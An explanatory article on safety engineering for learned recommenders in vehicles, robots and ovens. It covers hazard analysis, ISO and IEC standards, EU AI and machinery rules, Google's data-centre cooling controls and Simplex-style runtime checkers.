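# Safety assurance for AI that recommends actions to vehicles, robots and appliances

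## How an AI recommendation becomes a machine's action

Safety assurance means making a machine acceptably safe and gathering evidence that it is. Engineers have long done this for machines whose software follows written rules. Driverless cars, robots and some household appliances now also contain a recommender, a model trained on data that proposes the machine's next action, such as a lane change, an arm movement or a heating schedule. Other software, a piece of hardware or a person then accepts, alters or refuses the proposal. If a separate part of the machine does this before the machine acts, that part is called the checker.

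Three machines serve as examples throughout. A driverless taxi uses an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is switched on. A household robot with wheels and an arm fetches and tidies on spoken instruction. An internet-connected oven with a camera and a thermometer proposes cooking temperatures and times. A mistake by the taxi can kill within a second. A mistake by the oven usually takes many minutes to start a fire, though the owner may have left the house by then.

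### One turn of the control cycle

The taxi is approaching a parked van at 10 metres a second (all figures in this example are illustrative). Its cameras, radar and laser scanners take readings, from which estimation software works out that the van is 30 metres ahead and a cyclist is 8 metres behind in the next lane. Using this description of the surroundings, or the camera images directly, the recommender proposes a path that shifts the car 1.5 metres to the left over three seconds. The checker tests the path against conditions such as the cyclist's likely position, then passes it on, changes it or rejects it. A low-level controller converts the approved path into a steering angle and a brake pressure, and motors apply them. The car moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again a tenth of a second later.

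Some driving networks output steering and throttle commands directly instead of a path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, describes such commands as hard to constrain and interpret. Software can check a path against the drivable area, other road users and the planned route. In industrial plants, recommenders similarly propose setpoints, which are target values such as a water temperature, and simpler controllers reach them. Fixed rules control a single valve well. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, an engineer who helped build Google's cooling system, calls that task a terrible use of AI.

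The effect of an error depends on where in the cycle it starts. Suppose low sun blinds the taxi's camera and the cyclist drops out of the readings. The estimate then describes an empty lane. The recommender proposes a move that would be sensible in an empty lane, and a checker that relies on the same estimate approves it, each working correctly. An error that starts in the recommender is easier to stop, because the checker can compare the bad path with an accurate estimate. The checker can also fail, either by approving a dangerous path or by rejecting a safe one. Rejecting a safe path can cause harm too, because a taxi that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The low-level controller may follow a good path badly, for example by oversteering on a wet road. Finally, the hardware can fail. If the switch that powers the oven's heating element sticks closed, the element keeps heating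 whatever the software outputs, and only a separate thermal cut-out will stop it.

These errors can lead to accidents, but they are not accidents themselves. A hazard is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The same half-metre drift that creates almost no risk on an empty street creates a great deal beside a cyclist, so the recommender's errors can't be graded by size alone.

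### How a recommender is learned

A conventional oven controller follows rules that a person wrote, such as switching the heater on when the temperature is below the target. Anyone who reads the code can predict what the oven will do. A learned recommender usually uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples many times.

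For driving, the examples come mostly from logs of people or expert programs driving, and the network learns to reproduce the expert's path. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, took another approach to control a building's cooling plant. They trained ten networks to predict the plant's energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits, based on 50 measurements and 12 settings. Every five minutes, the software generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings and discarded any predicted to breach a limit. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalizing those on which the ten networks disagreed.

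In either system, the code specifies the arithmetic, but the behaviour comes from the numbers, and no single number stands for a rule such as "slow down near children". Early versions of a model built by Luo and colleagues predicted energy use well on average but ignored the settings, which made them useless for choosing settings. The training data came from a rule-based controller that rarely changed its settings, so the network could predict energy use well from weather and load alone. Neither the code nor the usual error score revealed the fault. The team found it only by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers running, and checking whether the prediction changed. According to Guan and colleagues, a jointly trained driving system may similarly rely on the car's own speed and route while making too little use of the camera images.

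The household robot is likely to contain a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Such a model can act on "put the glasses away" even if no programmer has defined a glass or a cupboard. Some of these models also produce a written account of their reasoning. Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the models' known risks, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the robot will move sensibly.

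### When feedback corrects an error and when it compounds one

Because the cycle repeats, a machine can recover from many of its own mistakes. Suppose the taxi is a distance *e* from the centre of its lane, and each cycle steers it back by *g* times its current distance. After *n* cycles, the error is (1 − *g*)ⁿ*e*. With *g* = 0.5, an error of 40 centimetres shrinks to 20, then 10, then 5. With *g* = 2.5, the same cycle overcorrects, and the car moves to 60 centimetres off centre on the other side, then 90 on the first side, then 135 on the other (illustrative figures). Late readings can also destabilise the car, because it then steers against an error it no longer has.

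Engineers can use a rough model if the controller corrects its errors quickly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe a controller that Google tested in 2018 on the fans and water valves of a server floor. It planned a sequence of actions, carried out only the first, took new measurements and planned again 30 seconds later. It used a linear model learned from three hours of deliberately varying the controls within a safe range. Although the real physics is not linear, this model was enough to hold temperatures and air pressures near their targets.

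A learned recommender has no such fixed *g*. Its response to an error depends on what it learned, and good drivers seldom provide examples of a car half out of its lane. A small mistake therefore takes the taxi into a situation that was rare in training, where the next recommendation is likely to be worse and take it further out. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model learned from and those in which it is used. Here the recommender's own errors cause the shift, but snow, an unfamiliar kitchen or ageing equipment can also cause one. Luo and colleagues observed heat exchangers losing efficiency over months as they fouled, then regaining it at once after cleaning, so data from just before the cleaning no longer described how the plant behaved.

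Feedback also cannot remove an error in the measurement it relies on. If the oven's thermometer reads 10 degrees low, the controller will hold the oven 10 degrees too hot. In one of the cooling plants, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to deliver water at 45°F delivered it at 43°F by the main sensor. The learned system picked up the offset from data and output a setpoint of 47°F, which saved energy. But when a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the learned correction will be wrong until new data arrive.

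### Three degrees of authority

The same recommender can be harmless or dangerous depending on how its output is used. With advice, a person reads the recommendation and decides whether to carry it out. With action inside fixed limits, the machine carries out recommendations without asking anyone, provided they fall within a range engineers set beforehand. Under direct control, the recommender controls the machine throughout its normal operation, and nobody approves individual actions, though checks may remain.

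The connected oven starts by giving advice. It proposes 180°C for 40 minutes, and the owner presses start. If the manufacturer lets it trim the temperature during cooking, for example by up to 15 degrees, it acts inside fixed limits. Home appliances of this kind already exist. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* mentions Nest thermostats, which use machine learning to automate energy savings. The household robot also belongs inside fixed limits, with caps on its speed and gripping force, although its owner's instruction leaves most of its movements open. In the driverless taxi, the AI controls the vehicle directly.

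Whether a person can approve each recommendation depends partly on how quickly the machine must act. Nobody can approve ten steering recommendations a second, so the taxi's AI has to steer without approval, while an oven's user has time to respond. Even when there is time, a person who must approve many recommendations in a row is an imperfect safeguard. An AI's authority to act can also change during a machine's life, and Google's data centres are the best-known example.

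### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove it interact in ways that fixed rules handle poorly. Google began applying machine learning to the problem in 2014 and later brought in DeepMind, its AI laboratory. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team trained neural networks on logs from thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check whether a recommended action would break an operating limit. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

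At this stage the system only gave advice. Gao told Sequoia Capital that experts reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. The experts tried even some recommendations that looked plainly wrong to them, and energy use fell.

The operators asked for more automation. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), they had learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gao recalled that they were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for the next instruction. 9to5Google reported another motive, that automation would allow finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. Neither of Google's two posts gives the number of recommendations the operators had rejected, which would have shown how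 much their review was catching.

By August 2018 the system was directly controlling cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud took a snapshot of the sensors, predicted the effect of possible actions, and sent the best of the permitted ones to the site, where the local control system checked them again before acting. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does |
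|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the networks have low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Tests each action against the operators' constraints in the cloud, then against local constraints on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a breach |
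| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Run the plant whenever AI control ends |
| Human override | Supersedes any AI action, at any time |

Only the uncertainty estimate depends wholly on the networks, so the others can still help when the predictions are wrong. The backup rules are an example of a trusted controller, a simpler controller that engineers have already shown to behave safely and that can take over from the recommender.

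Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. So although Google called this direct control, it was close to action inside fixed limits. How much such limits reduce savings varies with the plant. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, simulated the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer and found a possible saving of 30.1 percent, which fell only to 27.8 percent when they restricted how fast the equipment could change its settings.

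When autonomous control launched, Google's plants needed 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically. Nine months later the improvement was around 30 percent. Gamble and Gao credit the growing stock of training data, which is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. When savings rose during a later trial, Luo and colleagues listed more data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible explanations. The drop from 40 to 30 percent also doesn't show how much the narrower limits reduced savings, because the two figures come from different tests and use different measures.

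Later publications add more about the method than about Google's own plants. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats the 2016 figure as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable. The 2016 figure dates from when the AI only gave advice and people carried out every action. There is also some doubt about whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed unless a public primary source establishes it.

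Luo and colleagues (2022) give the fullest technical account. They used an algorithm similar to Google's at a university and at a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the learned system and a well-tuned rule-based controller, and the team compared only hours with similar weather and load. This method is more reliable than a comparison with past records, and the savings it found were smaller, at 9 and 13 percent. The learned system could take control only after an operator at the site flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce any permitted action, and either company could also turn it off by hand.

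Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the system would never recommend a forbidden setting, because software can compare a setting with its limit before sending it. They could not guarantee that the resulting temperatures and flows would stay within their limits, because those depended on the weather, the building and whether the networks had predicted correctly.

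## Deciding what the AI may recommend and how safe it must be

Somebody has to choose the limits that a checker checks against. In Google's cooling plants, the limits came from operators who already knew the equipment. The maker of a new machine has to work them out by hazard analysis, which usually takes five steps. Engineers state the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the machine must work. They list the hazards that could arise there and rate each one. They then set a safety requirement for each hazard they can't tolerate and assign that requirement to a part of the machine.

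### The five steps for an oven

For the connected oven, the operating domain might be a home kitchen where an adult cooks food in ovenproof dishes. Some owners will use the oven outside this domain, for example to dry wet shoes, so engineers also consider foreseeable misuse.

To list hazards, they can take each output of the recommender and ask what would happen if it were too high, too low, too early, too late or missing. Too high a temperature could set grease alight, and too low a temperature could undercook chicken and cause food poisoning. The AI partly introduces the undercooking hazard, because an ordinary oven gives no advice about chicken. Starting too early could heat the oven while the owner is out and something flammable is inside.

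The engineers then rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people and how often it is likely to occur. A fire rates high on severity even if it is rare. They must be able to test the resulting requirement. For example, they can test "the inside of the oven shall never exceed 300°C" (an illustrative limit), but "recommend sensible temperatures" is too vague to test.

The last step determines how much anyone has to trust the AI. The engineers can assign the 300-degree requirement to a thermal cut-out, a switch that disconnects the heating element without any software, and have the checker reject requests above 250°C as a first line of defence. Meeting this requirement then doesn't depend on the recommender. Undercooked chicken is harder to prevent because no simple switch can detect it. The checker has to identify that the dish contains chicken, possibly from the same camera image that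 the recommender used.

### What two protections are worth

Suppose the recommender makes 10 requests a year that would cause a fire if the oven carried them out. The checker misses 1 unsafe request in 1,000, and the cut-out fails 1 time in 10,000 (all figures in this calculation are illustrative). If the failures are independent, the expected number of dangerous events per oven per year is:

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.000001

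That is one event in a million oven-years, or about one a year if a million households own the oven.

Suppose both protections rely on one temperature sensor, and a fault in this sensor disables both on 1 unsafe request in 10,000. The shared fault alone causes 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 events per household a year, a thousand times the earlier figure. The same million households would have about a thousand events a year. Improving the checker would hardly help, because the total would stay at about 0.001 even if the checker missed only 1 request in a million. Giving the cut-out its own sensor, such as a metal strip that bends as it heats, removes the shared cause.

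A recommender and a checker that share a camera image can also fail together, as with the taxi's missing cyclist. If both misjudge an unfamiliar dish in one of the 10 unsafe requests each year, the rate rises about a hundredfold, from 0.000001 to about 0.0001, even though the checker's average score on ordinary dishes hasn't changed.

A fire can start without an unsafe request. Suppose an owner leaves a cloth in the oven and accepts a recommendation of 220°C for bread. The checker passes the request because the temperature is normal for bread, and the oven heats correctly, staying far below the cut-out's limit. The cloth may still catch fire. Multiplying failure rates would not reveal this danger, because neither protection has failed. If such a fire occurred once in 10,000 oven-years, it would be a hundred times as frequent as the fires in the first calculation. The remedy is to add the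 hazard to the list with a new requirement, such as having the camera confirm that the oven is empty before preheating.

### Rating hazards on the road

Car makers rate hazards using ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation and score the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from E0, for situations too unlikely to consider, to E4, for those that take up more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability runs from C0, for events that people can generally control, to C3, for events where fewer than nine in ten of the people involved could avoid the harm.

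The three scores determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. If every score is at least 1, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. The ratings below for the driverless taxi are illustrative.

| What the taxi does wrongly | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
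|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves towards a cyclist in the next lane | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Brakes hard for no reason with a car close behind | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Creeps forward while a passenger steps out | S2 | E3 | C3 | B |
| Scrapes a wall at walking pace | S1 | E3 | C2 | Quality management |

Removing the driver can raise the level, because only the cyclist can then react to the taxi's swerve. With an alert driver, the swerve might score C2, which would lower it to level C.

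A higher level requires more rigorous design, review and testing. It also sets a numerical target for hardware. At level D, random hardware faults should cause the dangerous behaviour less than once in 100 million hours of operation. ISO 26262 has no equivalent figure for a neural network's mistakes. Its software methods rely on engineers writing code from a specification and tracing each requirement to particular lines, which they can't do for a trained network.

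The standard lets engineers get around this problem by splitting a level D requirement between two independent parts. One permitted split assigns all of level D to one part, which can be a conventional checker, and only quality management to the other, which can be the learned recommender. The split is worthless if one fault can disable both parts, as with the oven's shared sensor.

### Harm from a car that works as designed

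ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. The taxi failed to see the cyclist in low sun because its camera wasn't good enough for the situation, even though nothing had malfunctioned. As cars began to rely on sensors to interpret their surroundings, accidents of this kind became a large part of the risk, and an analysis that looked only for faults would miss them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this gap under the heading "safety of the intended functionality". It defines a functional insufficiency as a limitation in the design, such as a camera that fails in glare. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the limitation into dangerous behaviour, such as driving west at sunset. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. The cloth in the oven is the same kind of problem, although ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles.

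Engineers working to ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce known hazards by improving the design or narrowing the operating domain, such as by keeping a self-driving taxi off certain roads at sunset. They search for unknown hazards with varied simulation and road testing. This search could continue indefinitely, so the developer must decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable and what evidence would be enough to stop.

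### Requirements for a component that learns

Neither standard explains how to turn a vehicle-level requirement into requirements for training data. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, was written for that task. It covers AI, mainly machine learning, in mass-produced road vehicles and addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and hardware faults. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

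*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the method to a network that finds road signs in camera images. An ISO 26262 analysis first sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins then derives three requirements for the network from this limit and the vehicle's braking ability. The network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path. In more than 99 percent of frames, it must not report a sign that doesn't exist. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a misplaced sign may seem to apply to the wrong road.

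A network's detection rate per frame supports a claim about how often the vehicle misses stop signs only with evidence about how misses cluster. Suppose the network detects signs in 95 percent of frames, the camera takes 10 frames of each sign, and a single detection is enough to make the car stop (illustrative figures). If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 10 frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in every frame, perhaps because a branch covers it, also scores 95 percent, and the car would drive through 1 stop sign in 20. At 10 frames a second, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce a phantom sign every 10 seconds on average, which is tolerable only if later software compares several frames or consults a map.

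Developers can't train a network directly on "within 1.2 metres", so Hawkins translates the three requirements into one score, mean average precision. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The network must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. A combined score can hide a weakness in one of its components, so the developer must also justify that 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three original requirements.

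Developers then set requirements for the data, which is the largest departure from older practice. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's camera, contain British road signs, have accurate labels and cover each viable combination of conditions. The dataset in Hawkins's example fails some of these requirements at first. Its roughly 52,000 images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs not used in Britain. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones and inspect a sample. The synthetic images nominally meet the coverage requirement, but good results on them are weaker evidence than good results on real rain, since the network may respond to quirks of the image generator.

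A separate group creates the final test images and adds difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The developers still have to establish how much real fog that represents. If that amount falls short of the requirement, they could let the car operate only up to a certain density of fog, which would mean revising the operating domain they started with.

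Correct behavior is easier to specify for a sign detector than for a recommender. A stop sign is either present or absent, so people can label the right answer. There may be many safe paths around a parked van, and a path's safety depends on what a nearby cyclist does next. A developer can still require outcomes, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, but testing them means simulating or driving the whole vehicle, and it is often more practical to enforce them with a checker.

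### Robots in factories and homes

The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, has one part for robot makers and another for the integrators who install the robots. It assumes a workplace with trained staff and an integrator who assesses the risks of each installation. The protections include stopping the robot when a person comes too close, and limiting its speed and force where people and robots share a space. Engineers grade the reliability of each safety function by performance level, from a to e. In the usual method, the required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm, much as in ISO 26262.

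None of this transfers easily to household robots. No integrator visits the home, furniture gets moved, and toddlers may be nearby. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, fits better. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, and lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard. But it predates vision-language-action models, and its general requirement to keep such decisions from causing unacceptable risk includes no method for showing that a learned model complies.

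Both standards rely heavily on stopping the robot. A robot on a wide wheeled base can usually stop safely by cutting power to its motors, whereas a two-legged robot that does so may fall on someone. ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, but it doesn't solve the problem for homes, where a person may be unable to move out of the way.

### Household appliances

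The oven falls under IEC 60335-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard for household appliances. According to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), manufacturers use it with a separate part for each type of appliance. One annex contains rules for software, and the 2020 edition added another on cybersecurity for appliances that receive commands over public networks. The standard generally does not cover children playing with an appliance, or people who can't use it safely without supervision. A manufacturer whose oven accepts spoken requests should probably consider both groups.

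A companion standard for automatic controls, IEC 60730-1, sorts software functions into three classes. Class A functions play no part in safety. Class B functions prevent an appliance from becoming unsafe, for example by stopping it from overheating. Class C functions prevent special hazards, such as an explosion from a gas burner. The connected oven's manufacturer would want the recommender in class A and the software that limits temperature in class B.

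IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), an October 2025 amendment, makes this division easier to describe by defining safety-related software and ways to separate it from other functions. These range from using different microprocessors to giving each function its own memory, timing and error checks on a single processor. The separation keeps a crash in the recipe software from corrupting the temperature limit.

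The amendment's new software definitions do not mention AI or machine learning, and neither does the catalogue's list of changes in the 2020 edition. The standards therefore offer a good way to isolate a learned recommender but little help in judging one. Typical software checks detect faults such as corrupted memory, a stuck register or a clock running at the wrong speed. A network that misidentifies chicken would pass them all if its processor worked correctly. A manufacturer that wanted to give the network a class B function would have to find other evidence, perhaps by borrowing from ISO/PAS 8800.

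### What European law requires

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the EU also has binding rules, which it changed in July 2026. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, and an AI system inside a product can qualify as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The omnibus text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used only for convenience or optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

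A recommender's legal status therefore depends on the engineering around it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the omnibus became law, classify AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component if the design allows its failure to start a fire, cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. A thermostat that learns a household's routine normally doesn't count, because its failure leads only to discomfort or higher bills. By the same reasoning, an independent cut-out could keep the oven's recommender outside the definition, but a learned checker would fall inside it because its purpose is to prevent harm.

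AI that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product also belongs to a category for which EU law requires outside assessment. If a manufacturer can assess such a product itself because it follows official standards, the AI is still high-risk. For radio equipment, which includes appliances with Wi-Fi, manufacturers may assess safety themselves even if they don't follow such standards. The AI in a connected electric oven is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, even if it could start a fire. The same AI in a gas oven could be high-risk, because gas appliances need outside approval of their design.

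Makers of high-risk AI must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. The omnibus postponed these duties.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself |
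| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

If a product model is already on the market when the duties that apply to it begin, it may stay on sale unchanged, and this includes new units. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly.

The omnibus removed machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the regulation's starting date did not change. According to the European Parliament's summary, from January 2027 outside assessment is compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and for such systems built into machines. A camera system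 that learned to recognise people and stops a robot arm could fall into this group, but a learned recommender that only plans the arm's movements might not if the arm has a conventional safety stop.

On a narrow reading, "self-evolving" covers only systems that go on learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company that would gain business from a wider reading, sets out the case for including models that stopped learning before release, on the grounds that training already made their behaviour hard to predict. The Commission's guide to the regulation should help, but its editors had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions in November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. With less than two months until the regulation applies, makers of models that no longer learn can't be sure whether they need an outside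 assessor.

The household robot may not come under these machinery rules, because the regulation excludes household appliances that the EU's electrical or radio rules already cover. Its maker first has to establish whether a mobile robot with an arm is a household appliance. The AI Act applies to the driverless taxi mainly through vehicle legislation, which is due to absorb corresponding requirements. UN rules on automated driving also require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

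## Blocking or correcting an unsafe action before it is carried out

Some limits need only a comparison. For example, the oven's checker rejects any requested temperature above 250°C. Limits on a moving machine are harder to enforce because the machine can't stop at once. A taxi travelling at 10 metres a second that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop (illustrative figures). If it is 12 metres from a parked van, braking can no longer prevent a collision. The checker has to step in earlier, while a safe action is still possible.

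The oven has a mild version of the same problem, because its element keeps giving off heat after the power is off. If that heat adds 15 degrees, software that must keep the oven below 300°C has to cut the power at 285°C.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Many checkers follow the Simplex architecture, which originally had nothing to do with AI. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) proposed it so that factories could install new control software without stopping production. The new software runs the plant while simpler, trusted software stands ready to take over. Running three copies of a program and following the majority wouldn't work, because a new version installed on one copy would be outvoted by the other two, and if it were installed on two copies, any bug in it would control the plant.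 In a demonstration, audience members rewrote the program that was balancing an upside-down pendulum, inserting any bugs they liked, and control of the pendulum got no worse.

In an AI system, the learned recommender takes the place of the new software, alongside a trusted controller and a switching rule. In each cycle, a monitor reads the machine's state and tests whether the trusted controller could still bring the machine to safety from there. The recommender's action goes through unless the machine is about to leave the set of recoverable states, in which case the trusted controller takes over.

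For the taxi approaching the van, the trusted controller might brake at 4 m/s², which could stop the car in time from any distance above 12.5 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another metre between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the trusted controller at 13.5 metres. The trusted controller doesn't need to drive well. Sha and colleagues compare such a backup to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive.

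An engineer can show that a machine is safe without knowing how its recommender works. Slagel, White and colleagues proved this at NASA in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, using software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The engineer has to establish that the machine starts in a safe state, that it can still recover whenever the monitor notices a problem, and that the trusted controller keeps it safe from then on.

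One of their examples has two drones flying towards each other. The trusted controller moves one drone sideways with acceleration *A*, so it needs √(2*D*/*A*) seconds to open a gap of *D* metres. If neither drone flies faster than *V* and the monitor checks every *τ* seconds, the switch must happen while they are still more than this far apart:

*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

With a gap of 20 metres, a top speed of 15 m/s and a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s² (illustrative figures), the switching distance is 143 metres if the monitor checks every tenth of a second and 170 metres if it checks once a second. A monitor that checks less frequently therefore takes control from the recommender more often, even if the recommender is flying well.

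The rule for returning control to the recommender needs as much care as the rule for removing it. In the drone example, the recommender may resume once the other drone is more than *D* metres behind. If control returned as soon as the machine was barely recoverable again, the machine could switch rapidly between the two controllers and become unstable as a result. The condition for returning control is therefore usually stricter than the condition for removing it.

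### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built the Simplex design for two real machines. In each, a neural network runs under ordinary Linux on one part of a chip, and the monitor and trusted controller run on another part. Only that second part can command the motors. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, stops a crash or an attack in one part from spreading to the other. Three of the seven authors have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor.

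The first machine balances a rod upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and how fast each is changing. The team calculated an instability index, *x*ᵀ*Px*, in which the matrix *P* weights these four numbers. The index is 0 when the rod is upright and still, and the team chose *P* so that the trusted controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches from the network to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1, and switches back only when the index falls below 0.1.

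When the rod received a hard push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the trusted controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. The monitor also switches if the network's output arrives late. This could realistically happen, since the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

Strictly, the monitor should have tested the predicted next state, because one bad command could move the rod from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. The team skipped this test to save computing time. They argued that their estimate of the recoverable region was well inside the true one, and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a taxi's developer would need a proof or a measured margin.

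The second machine was a small rover that drove a 20-metre course of corridors. It is hard to write equations for everything that might appear in a corridor, so the team used distances instead of an instability index. As the rover nears an obstacle, the trusted controller caps its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops it. A person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The pendulum needs no such step because a low index shows that the disturbance is over, whereas a stopped rover may still have an obstacle in front of it.

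In an ordinary run, the rover reached the end without a stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond laser scan. The team then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training, but the speed caps took effect and the rover finished the course. The team recorded no false stops and no missed obstacles. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but the team describes individual runs and gives no collision rates, so it is unclear how often the mechanism would fail.

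The rover also has two weaknesses that would show up in the previous section's calculations. The network and the monitor depend on the same laser scanner, so one fault could give both wrong data. The team also shrank the safety zones at the rover's sides, because full-sized zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit.

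### Testing an action together with the fallback

The pendulum's monitor relies on a map of recoverable states the team worked out in advance. Such a map is hard to produce for a machine with many moving parts or a changing environment. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) instead tests one specific plan in each cycle.

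Suppose the taxi is 14 metres from the van and the recommender proposes holding 10 m/s for another tenth of a second. A backup planner adds braking to a standstill after that. The checker simulates the whole plan, which takes 13.5 metres: 1 metre of driving and 12.5 metres of braking. The taxi has enough room, so it carries out the first action and stores the braking plan. A tenth of a second later, the van is 13 metres away and the recommender again proposes holding 10 m/s. The new plan would also take 13.5 metres, so the checker rejects it. The taxi carries out the stored braking plan instead and stops half a metre from the van.

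The machine always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the recommender proposes. This follows by induction, because the machine starts with a safe plan and the checker replaces it only with another plan that it has found safe. The backup planner can also be unreliable, even a neural network, because the checker tests its plans in the same way and rejects bad ones. If the checker runs out of time, the machine continues with the stored plan. Control returns to the recommender as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

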